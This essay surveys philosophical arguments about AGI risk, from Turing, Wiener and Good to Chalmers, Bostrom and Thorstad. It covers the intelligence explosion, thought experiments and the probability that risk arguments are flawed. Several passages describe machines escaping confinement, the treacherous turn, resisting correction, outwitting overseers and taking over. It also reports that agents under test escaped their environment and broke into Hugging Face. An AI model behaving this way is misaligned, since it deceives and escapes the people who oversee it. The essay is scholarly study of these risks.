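# Philosophical arguments about the risks of artificial general intelligence: confinement, control, machine values and the development race

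## What are the arguments about AGI risk, and who made them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Since the early 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that building one could end in disaster. For most of that time they had no capable system to test the claim on, so they relied on arguments and thought experiments.

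They argue, roughly, that machines may come to think much better than people do. A machine that capable may pursue aims its makers never intended, and people may be unable to confine it or switch it off. Competing developers also have reasons to build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. Each claim needs its own support, and a critic can accept one and reject another.

### The terms

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, define AGI in nearly the same way, and contrast it with the narrow systems of their day, each of which could do little beyond a single task such as playing board games or driving. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

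An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second category includes outcomes that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever remove. The threshold for "catastrophic" risk is lower. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reserve the word for serious worldwide damage with ten million deaths or more. Such a disaster could easily leave humanity's long-term prospects intact.

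Authors use "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely, often interchangeably. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, introduce AGI as something expected to exceed human intelligence in every aspect, then apply the term to any non-human agent at human level or above. They counted seven names for roughly this kind of machine in the papers they reviewed, including "strong AI" and "superintelligent agent". The arguments don't work equally well at every level of ability, so readers have to check which kind of machine an author means. Chalmers, for instance, thought that confining a superintelligence was almost certainly impossible, but was more hopeful about confining the first human-level systems.

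### From Turing to the present

The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863, before computers existed, that machines would one day hold real supremacy over the world. Alan Turing had Butler in mind in his 1951 "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Turing supposed, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. He reasoned that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists this passage as an argument for a potentially rapid step from machine intelligence to machine takeover. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from 1951, in which Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but added that even so our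 species should feel greatly humbled.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disputed the idea that a machine must always stay under its makers' control. Many people believed this because they thought nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) cited existing programs that played checkers and adjusted their own strategy from the record of past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

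Wiener drew two warnings from this. The first was that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing, so the power to stop it helps little if nobody knows in time that they should. The second was that a machine's purpose may differ from what people want. A bottle factory run for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a machine that learns strategy from war games may win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game do not match what the country wants. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Sixty years of writing on control and machine values grew out of roughly these two points.

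In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965), a statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out that condition when they quote the passage.

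Good was mostly hopeful. He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He guessed that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he noted that its value might be negative. He later changed his mind. In biographical notes from 1998, quoted in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". His reason, an early and very brief version of the race argument, was that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

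Good had remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and this stayed true for decades. According to Chalmers, academics largely ignored it, and people discussed it in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a small independent organisation. Two arguments from 2008 made the worry more specific. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of that institute, argued that a machine could destroy people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it might use for something else. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, reasoned from economic theory that a machine with almost any goal would achieve it better with more resources and with its own survival assured. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise the implication that mere indifference to human values could be enough to make a powerful AGI an existential threat.

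Chalmers then brought the subject to academic philosophy. He restated Good's reasoning as numbered premises with a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. In 2012 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, did something similar for the part of the argument about goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence alone would therefore not make a machine give up a foolish goal. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot supply them. Bostrom also generalised Omohundro's point into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means.

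Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these arguments into one long argument and added the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak or watched, but differently once it can act freely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented the bleakest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They meant the title literally, at least for a superintelligence built with anything like present methods.

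Most of these authors were writing about machines that did not exist. By December 2026, AI systems could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and were doing a growing share of the research used to develop their successors. Between May and July of that year, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment reached the internet and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Broadly capable machines, machines that help build other machines, and failures of confinement are therefore no longer hypothetical, but superintelligence and its behavior still are.

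### A count of the literature

McLean and colleagues, mostly specialists in human factors and system safety, conducted a systematic review to find out how much of this discussion had appeared in academic journals. A systematic review fixes its search terms and inclusion rules in advance so that others can repeat it. On 26 August 2020 they searched three databases for journal articles on the risks of AI at or above human level and found 136 records, or 97 without duplicates. They screened titles and abstracts, then read the remaining articles in full, which left eleven. The bibliographies of those eleven yielded another five, for a total of sixteen. The reviewers assumed that AGI would arrive, so their results are not evidence about whether it will.

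Eight of the sixteen were philosophical discussions. Five applied some kind of model, two examined existing legal and risk-management arrangements, and one was a survey of public perceptions. The philosophical eight are a mixed group:

- Armstrong and colleagues (2012) considered an oracle AI, a machine that can answer questions and do nothing else.
- Yampolskiy (2012) treated confinement as a security problem and proposed defences against escape.
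- Brundage (2014) examined the limits of machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that reason or act morally.
- Goertzel and Pitt (2014) listed ways to tilt an AGI's development toward friendliness.
- Sotala and Gloor (2017) wrote about outcomes with suffering on such a scale that they could be worse than extinction.
- Boyles (2018) discussed whether machines could be capable of moral reasoning and judgement.
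- Pueyo (2018) asked what a superintelligence would do to society and the environment if it emerged from an economy shaped by neoliberal policy.
- Torres (2019) wrote about the race to build AGI, the difficulty of controlling it, and the danger of denying the risk.

From all sixteen articles McLean and colleagues drew six categories of risk:

- an AGI removing itself from the control of its owners or managers
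- an AGI that receives unsafe goals, or develops them
- the development of unsafe AGI, which includes the effects of a race to be first
- an AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management, meaning laws and risk procedures that are not up to the job
- existential risks.

These six categories do not divide the subject cleanly. The last is an outcome and the other five are ways of reaching it, and it is hard to say where unsafe goals stop and poor values begin. People have still used the list. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, includes it among its frameworks and describes it in *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).

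A bigger problem is that the search excluded books, conference papers and preprints, where most of the field's work has appeared, along with editorials and earlier reviews. These rules shut out *Superintelligence* and the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, which listed 314 references, fewer than a third of them articles in peer-reviewed journals. Even the essay by Chalmers, which appeared in a journal, is not among the sixteen. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that conference papers are a normal way to publish new work in computer science, and that unreviewed writing had shaped their own thinking. They defend the narrow search on the grounds that governments and international bodies rely on peer-reviewed work and may not take a risk seriously if little such work supports it. The figure of sixteen is therefore good evidence of how thin the journal literature was in 2020, but it is nearly useless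 as a measure of how much thought people had given to the problem.

The review also calls thought experiments a necessary starting point for research on AGI risk, because little was known about the actual risks. But these thought experiments had not led experts to agree. Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher and one of the authors listed above, disagreed about whether containment would fail and whether human attempts to make an AGI's goals safe would succeed.

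### Three kinds of constraint

Much of the debate is about safeguards, which writers have mostly classified by where they apply. Chalmers was the first to do this, separating internal constraints from external ones. Internal constraints concern how the machine itself works, above all what it values. Programmers who write the machine's goals directly can try to write good ones. If the machine learns instead, they can reward the behaviour they want and hope it acquires the right values. They might also give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people have time to study each generation before the next.

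External constraints concern the machine's relations with people. The main example is confinement, also called boxing or containment, which limits a system's contact with the outside world. Chalmers imagined raising the first systems inside a simulated world, where people could watch them before deciding whether to let them into ours. He wanted this even for machines whose designers believed they were benign, because the designers could be wrong.

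Both kinds of constraint work only if developers use them. Chalmers recognized that financial, intellectual or military competition might push developers to ignore them, but he mostly set the problem aside. Sotala and Yampolskiy addressed it by adding a third kind, societal proposals, which apply to the people who build the machines and range from doing nothing, through regulation, to an outright ban. They did not settle on a single proposal. For the medium term, they thought regulation, confinement and oracle AI were among the more promising ideas. For the long term, they preferred machines that learn human values or have minds built somewhat like ours.

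These categories overlap. Sotala and Yampolskiy classify oracle AI as internal design because the machine is built only to answer questions. McLean and colleagues describe the oracle of Armstrong and colleagues as a confined system, which makes it an external constraint as well. The categories are still useful because different arguments threaten different safeguards. A machine that can persuade people to release it defeats confinement, a mistake in its goals defeats internal design, and a rival developer who skips the precautions can undo either.

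The three kinds also depend on one another, because confinement gives developers time to check a machine's values and rules make them take that time. Of the sixteen studies in the review, McLean and colleagues found only one, from 2017, that analyzed all three together. In it, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause a disaster. Their tree includes review boards, containment and the safety of the machine's goals.

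## What can a thought experiment show about a machine nobody has built?

Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid ending civilisation reasonably well, even though nobody has seen it happen. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones. They can also work out how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide, using data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, treat asteroids as the exception among existential risks and don't think anyone can make a similar estimate for AI.

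The people who first worried about AGI had neither such a machine to observe nor small impacts to count, and many of them thought there might be no second try. McLean and colleagues repeat Bostrom's argument that if a machine redesigned itself, the original safety controls could become useless, so people would get only one chance to manage it properly. Even the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

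The claim about a single chance needs more care than the other two. It assumes that a machine could improve faster than people could respond. People reached that conclusion by argument, so the claim can't be independent evidence that argument was the only method available.

### Was it a necessary place to start?

People used thought experiments because they didn't know the actual risks. McLean and colleagues make the stronger claim that thought experiments were a "necessary" starting point, but other methods existed.

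Computer security gave reasons for pessimism about AI that didn't depend on imagining a superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues from the poor state of ordinary software, whose makers routinely have users agree that it comes with no guarantee of working, and from internet-connected devices that notoriously lack security. Researchers could also study weak systems, such as Wiener's checkers programs.

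Security engineers usually start by asking who the attacker is and what they want. Nothing in the practice of the time would have led them to answer "the program". The idea that a system might try to get out, or might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop behaving well, came from imagined cases. Once people have this idea, they can test weak systems for such behavior, but it is hard to see how they would have designed the test without it.

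The formal models in the review depended on scenarios even more, because a fault tree can't be built until somebody names the events that go in it. Bradley (2020) examined the international standard for risk management and found it vulnerable to unanticipated risks from AI. The article's threat model was built around Bostrom's treacherous turn. A survey about a catastrophe also has to describe one, but the only survey in the review, by Chen and Lee (2019), did not use the philosophers' scenarios. It asked people about AGI in twelve occupations, autonomous vehicles and smart homes, so it measured the effect they expected on those jobs and products.

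Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss a related objection in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Some critics say that society should guard against ordinary human recklessness and leave takeover scenarios alone. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may need those scenarios to work out which kinds of recklessness matter most. This seems right, but it is about the only sense in which the scenarios are necessary. Somebody had to imagine the disaster before anyone could model it or test for it, but that person didn't have to be a philosopher, and security work and experiments on weak programs could have gone on at the same time from the beginning.

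### Arguments in disguise

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, the basic puzzle is how anyone can learn about the real world merely by thinking about imagined scenarios. Norton, a philosopher of science, argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that pure thought can't produce new knowledge of the world and can only transform what people already know. He therefore regards a thought experiment as an ordinary argument in picturesque form. Its premises include facts about the world, often unstated, and it justifies belief in its outcome only as far as the written-out argument would. Norton was writing about the natural sciences but expected the account to work elsewhere.

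Norton collects pairs of thought experiments that reach opposite results. In one pair, the first thought experiment starts with a helicopter rotor that pushes down a mass *m* of air each second at speed *v*, producing a lift of *mv*. If the rotor's radius is doubled, it sweeps four times the area. If its rate of rotation is also halved, it moves 2*m* of air each second at speed *v*/2, so the lift is still *mv*. Repeating this forever results in an infinitely large rotor that stands still and holds up the helicopter. The second thought experiment starts with a small rotor at rest, which produces no lift, and still produces none however many times its size is doubled. At least one of the two must contain a false premise or a bad step, and finding it requires writing the argument out.

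Writing about AI also has pairs of analogies that point to opposite conclusions. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, compares people facing a superintelligence to ants in the path of a new motorway, whose builders destroy the anthill even though they have nothing against ants. Richards and three co-authors, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, compare people to the plants that make our oxygen. They argue that a superintelligence would depend on us for energy and computer chips, so it would want to keep us around.

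Both pictures are persuasive on a first reading, but they differ over one premise, which is whether the machine still needs people. In the ant analogy, the road crew doesn't need the ants. Richards and co-authors think a takeover would require a fully automated economy, which they consider a long way off. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could get what it needs sooner by trading on financial markets, manipulating people and breaking into computer systems. This disagreement is about automation and security, and people can investigate it without the ant analogy.

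Some philosophers think Norton goes too far. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments (2016)* objects that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never justifies any thought experiment in a deep sense. But writing out the premises is useful even if thought experiments are more than arguments.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, called thought experiments "intuition pumps". In Edge's *Intuition Pumps*, he recalls coining the term as a put-down for John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle had imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following rules, and concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Dennett objected that this works only because readers imagine too simple a case and then draw the obvious conclusion from it. He came to value intuition pumps as a way to get the imagination going, provided that people vary the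 details and check whether the intuition still holds.

Many AI scenarios would benefit from having their details varied. The paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips because that is its only goal, usually has no rivals, and its makers notice nothing until it is too late. If it had rivals, or its makers had a year's warning, the outcome would look less certain. Reassuring scenarios leave out just as much. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. It is easy to agree that they would when picturing one machine with one switch, but harder if the system has copied itself to many sites and the power grid depends on it.

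### Four jobs for an imagined case

Thought experiments work best against a claim that something can't happen, because one coherent counterexample is enough to refute it. McLean and colleagues describe a healthcare AGI that is ordered to eradicate cancer and finds it more efficient to eradicate the people who are genetically prone to it. This scenario doesn't have to be likely to refute the claim that a machine with a kind goal can't hurt anyone. Edmund Gettier refuted a definition of knowledge the same way in 1963, with two short invented cases.

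But careful critics rarely make claims that strong. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told the newspaper El País in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was very unlikely and speculative. No imagined case can refute the claim that something is very unlikely. We also have to check that an imagined case is coherent, since the infinite rotor looked coherent too.

A thought experiment can also reveal an unstated premise on its own, although finding the premise does not settle whether it is true. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer is simply not to build one. Imagining ten companies that each expect another to build it first shows that his advice assumes somebody can decide for everyone. Swoboda and colleagues find that it also assumes people would recognise a dangerous system before they had finished building it.

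Then there is the work of deriving what follows if certain conditions hold. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual case for catastrophe this way:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, the machine will probably want to survive and acquire resources.
3. It may improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.
4. When people notice that its goal is wrong and try to correct it, it will resist.
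5. By then it will be able to outwit them.

The derivation is useful because anyone who rejects the conclusion now has to pick a step to reject. But the conclusion is conditional, and sometimes it depends largely on a definition. When Swoboda and colleagues argue that people could not shut down a superintelligence, they rely on the definition of the word, which already includes superhuman planning and persuasion. A machine that fits the definition probably would anticipate the off switch, but the definition can't establish whether anyone will build one.

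Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who objects that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of ifs, and that the apocalypse doesn't happen if any one of them fails. The arithmetic partly supports him. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five hold only about 33% of the time. However, the steps may not be independent, since a machine clever enough for the third is more likely to manage the fifth. Yampolskiy also stresses that there are many routes to a dangerous AI. With two independent chains of five such steps, the chance that at least one is completed is about 55%.

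Those percentages are invented, and a thought experiment alone can't supply real ones. A vivid story can describe something common or something that will never happen, and extra detail tends to make a story more convincing while making it less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons forecasters gave in a 2022 tournament on existential risks and found mostly stories. In one, an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand them over. In another, it might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe people out by accident. In a third, it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. A forecaster could list many such stories without learning how likely each one is.

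### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a good argument might contain a mistake that nobody has spotted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to an estimate of risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Anyone who calculates a risk is really calculating P(X|A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The probability that people want is P(X):

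P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The second half of the sum is the part that reports leave out. Take a reassuring argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The overall risk is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original figure of one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so there is little point in refining the original calculation.

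The same formula can bring an estimate down. Take an alarming argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%. Suppose it has even odds of being sound, and that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if it isn't:

P(X) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.475

That gives 47.5%. A reader who thinks the argument has a one-in-ten chance of being sound gets 13.5%. Ord and colleagues point out this symmetry, though they were interested in very low estimates. They add that the correction barely matters for middling risks, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. But they were assuming small doubts, like those one has about published physics. Doubts about a philosophical argument can be much larger, and then the correction matters a great deal.

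To gauge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that top journals get. They treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers stay in print. They also distinguish errors in an argument's model, its theory and its calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one isotope's contribution out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the physical theory of his day did not include radioactivity.

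Their main case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. An influential analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk from one such disaster below two in a billion per year, but the argument had about thirty steps. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The reasoning did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but people could only ever have observed a planet that survived. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, but nobody knew that during those five years.

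Arguments about AGI contain little calculation, so arithmetic mistakes are a minor concern. These arguments are more likely to fail as Kelvin's did, because of something about intelligence or goals that nobody yet understands. Retraction rates can't measure how often this happens, since philosophers seldom retract a paper because its argument failed. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, so anyone who corrects a forecast in this way has to guess. They are right, but the formula still shows readers which guess to worry about, and it keeps both sides from quoting the probability an argument produces as though it were the actual risk.

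Ord and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce the doubt. A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, but arguments about AGI often aren't, because so many start from the same premises about goals. They also recommend having a "red team" of devil's advocates challenge the "blue team" that makes the assessment, and checking an estimate against the smaller, more common disasters it implies.

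### The charge of speculation

Eden complains that critics who call the whole debate illegitimate tend to attack film plots in which malevolent robots rise up against humanity. Nearly all serious authors reject that scenario and worry instead about machines that are indifferent to humans. This answers the critics who attack film plots, but it doesn't answer the stronger objections.

Only three of the sixteen articles in the McLean review described what their AGI would do. The rest discussed a generic system, but most formal methods of risk assessment need at least a description of the system's tasks and goals. Eden largely agrees, and concedes that unclear definitions of AI undermine attempts to assess its risks. A vaguely described machine is good enough for a counterexample or a conditional argument, but nearly useless for estimating risk.

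Critics also point to the shortage of peer-reviewed work. Swoboda and colleagues reply that they found hardly any scholarly publications that rigorously develop the sceptical case either. Most of it appears in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Their paper reconstructs three popular objections in numbered premises, much as Chalmers did for the intelligence explosion. One objection is that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, but they find little evidence that it has. This is a fair answer to that objection, but it has no bearing on whether the risk is real.

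A more serious complaint is that no observation could ever refute these claims. The treacherous turn is open to this complaint because a machine's bad behavior would count as evidence of the danger, while a machine that behaves well may only be biding its time. Yampolskiy admits that nobody can yet test a superintelligence for safety. He therefore reserves the word "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems, and calls doubt about future ones "skepticism".

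But the treacherous turn weakens only one kind of evidence, good behaviour under observation. Observation can still show other claims to be wrong. People who argue that confinement is difficult should expect small failures well before any large one, and the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was such a failure. If capable agents had stayed inside their test environments for years, that would have counted against the argument.

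Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, went further and compared to religion the belief that the Singularity, the upheaval that would follow an intelligence explosion, will arrive within about a century. They described three bases for believing in something so important and unseen. Rationalists need a proof or a very clear argument, empiricists need to perceive the thing directly, and fideists believe without evidence or even against it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord found no good argument for the Singularity and nothing to perceive, so they concluded that its believers are fideists. The observations they counted against the belief included that a sharp toddler could easily outdo any machine at conversation.

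The remark about the toddler no longer holds, and by their own empiricist standard that should count in favour of the belief. Their scheme also fails to account for ordinary precaution. An engineer builds a flood wall without having proved that a flood will come or seen it coming. And they attack the belief that the Singularity *will* come, whereas a case for safety work needs only a decent chance of it.

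The strongest of these objections, from Narayanan and Kapoor, concerns how big the chance is. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can justify these particular numbers, though they don't deny that people can in principle put probabilities on unique events. There is no comparable class of past events to count, and no theory from which to calculate the chance, as there is in physics for asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

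A forecaster's good track record is also little evidence that their estimates of rare risks are accurate. Imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart by one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion by another.

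*Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* replies with the case of the *Challenger* space shuttle, where engineers warned against the 1986 launch without large statistical trials to support them. It argues that when people can't avoid a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to use rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing else. The paper also rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss can justify almost anything, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This second point won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think those probabilities are worth very little.

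The first point should persuade them somewhat, because they make a forecast of their own. They say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they have no more past cases to count than anyone else. They advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A government that followed this advice wouldn't have to pick a single estimate, but it would still need to know whether those policies are enough if the risk is high, and it would have to return to the scenarios to judge that.

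## Would machine intelligence run far ahead of ours?

Many arguments about AGI assume that a machine could outthink people by a wide margin, and some also assume that this would happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Both assumptions go back to Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better successor. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his reasoning shows only that each machine could build a better one, not how much better. If the gains shrink quickly enough, machine intelligence could keep rising forever without passing a fairly low limit.

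### Chalmers's version

Chalmers split the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.

Chalmers dated the steps only loosely, expecting the first within centuries and using "soon" to mean within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try.

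Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, which now looks cautious.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible. Brain emulation on its own isn't either, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

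The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which in turn depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing intelligent machines rises at least in proportion.

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers also wrote a version without it. Take some capacity G, such as programming ability, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x can build. G amplifies itself if two things are true. People can build a system with more G than they have, and from then on a system with δ times as much G as another can also build systems with at least δ times as much. If the first machine, AI₁, has δ times our level of G, then:

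G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(us) ≥ δ × G(AI₁)

AI₁ can therefore build an AI₂ that improves on it by at least a factor of δ, and after *n* generations G is at least δⁿ times ours.

Programming ability matters mostly because other abilities might increase with it. Chalmers therefore added a second capacity, H, for something people care about, such as the ability to do science or take over the world. H doesn't have to rise as fast as G, as long as a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H. An explosion then requires a capacity that amplifies itself, a correlation between that capacity and others that matter, and systems that use their ability.

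### How quickly can the gains shrink?

If each generation is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

Now suppose that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Every machine still improves on its predecessor, as Good's reasoning requires, but growth levels off about 21% above the starting level. Nearly all of that gain comes from the first five generations.

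The results are very different if the gains shrink more slowly than by half each time. If each gain is 95% as large as the one before, the ceiling is about seven times the starting level. If each is 98% as large, the ceiling is about 130 times the starting level, and a hundredfold rise takes 144 generations. Whether the process gets near superintelligence therefore depends on small differences in a number that nobody has measured.

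The number of generations also doesn't determine a date. At one generation a year, 49 generations would take about half a century. Chalmers paired the argument with a separate "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers acknowledged that physics rules out endless doubling, but he saw little reason to think that human brains are close to the physical limits.

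### Where it could fail

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles by which part of the argument they threaten. Structural obstacles would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself for long. People might already be near the upper limit of intelligence or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains might shrink, as in the example above. He took diminishing returns most seriously, but answered that designers who are 10% more capable would probably make breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designed nothing of importance.

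A correlation obstacle would arise if machines became superb programmers without getting better at science, war or diplomacy. The intelligence explosion would still be real, but it would be uninteresting. Chalmers replied that such machines might be able to build other systems that had those abilities.

Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, can be situational, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money. They can also be motivational, when people don't want to build such machines or prevent others from doing so. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because their designers gave them an aversion to it or because they see that successors would not serve their interests. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though not certain to appear. When he discussed the subject with cadets at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the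 US government would not block the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build the machines first.

Something like a motivational defeater appeared in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Supporting a slowdown is easy, though, and the call won't act as a defeater unless developers slow down for long enough to matter.

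### Thorstad's doubts about growth

The most developed criticism is *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. He called these growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in an earlier working paper (Thorstad 2022), but "undersupported" in the published version, a weaker charge that is easier to defend.

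The assumptions about growth are strong. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, but many advocates expect faster growth. Thorstad cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. He compares this to a 1960 model of world population, which fitted past growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now projects that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

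Thorstad thinks extraordinary claims like these need extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest stay the same, it runs only ten times faster.
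- Growth uses up resources and runs into physical laws. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have bought only linear improvements.

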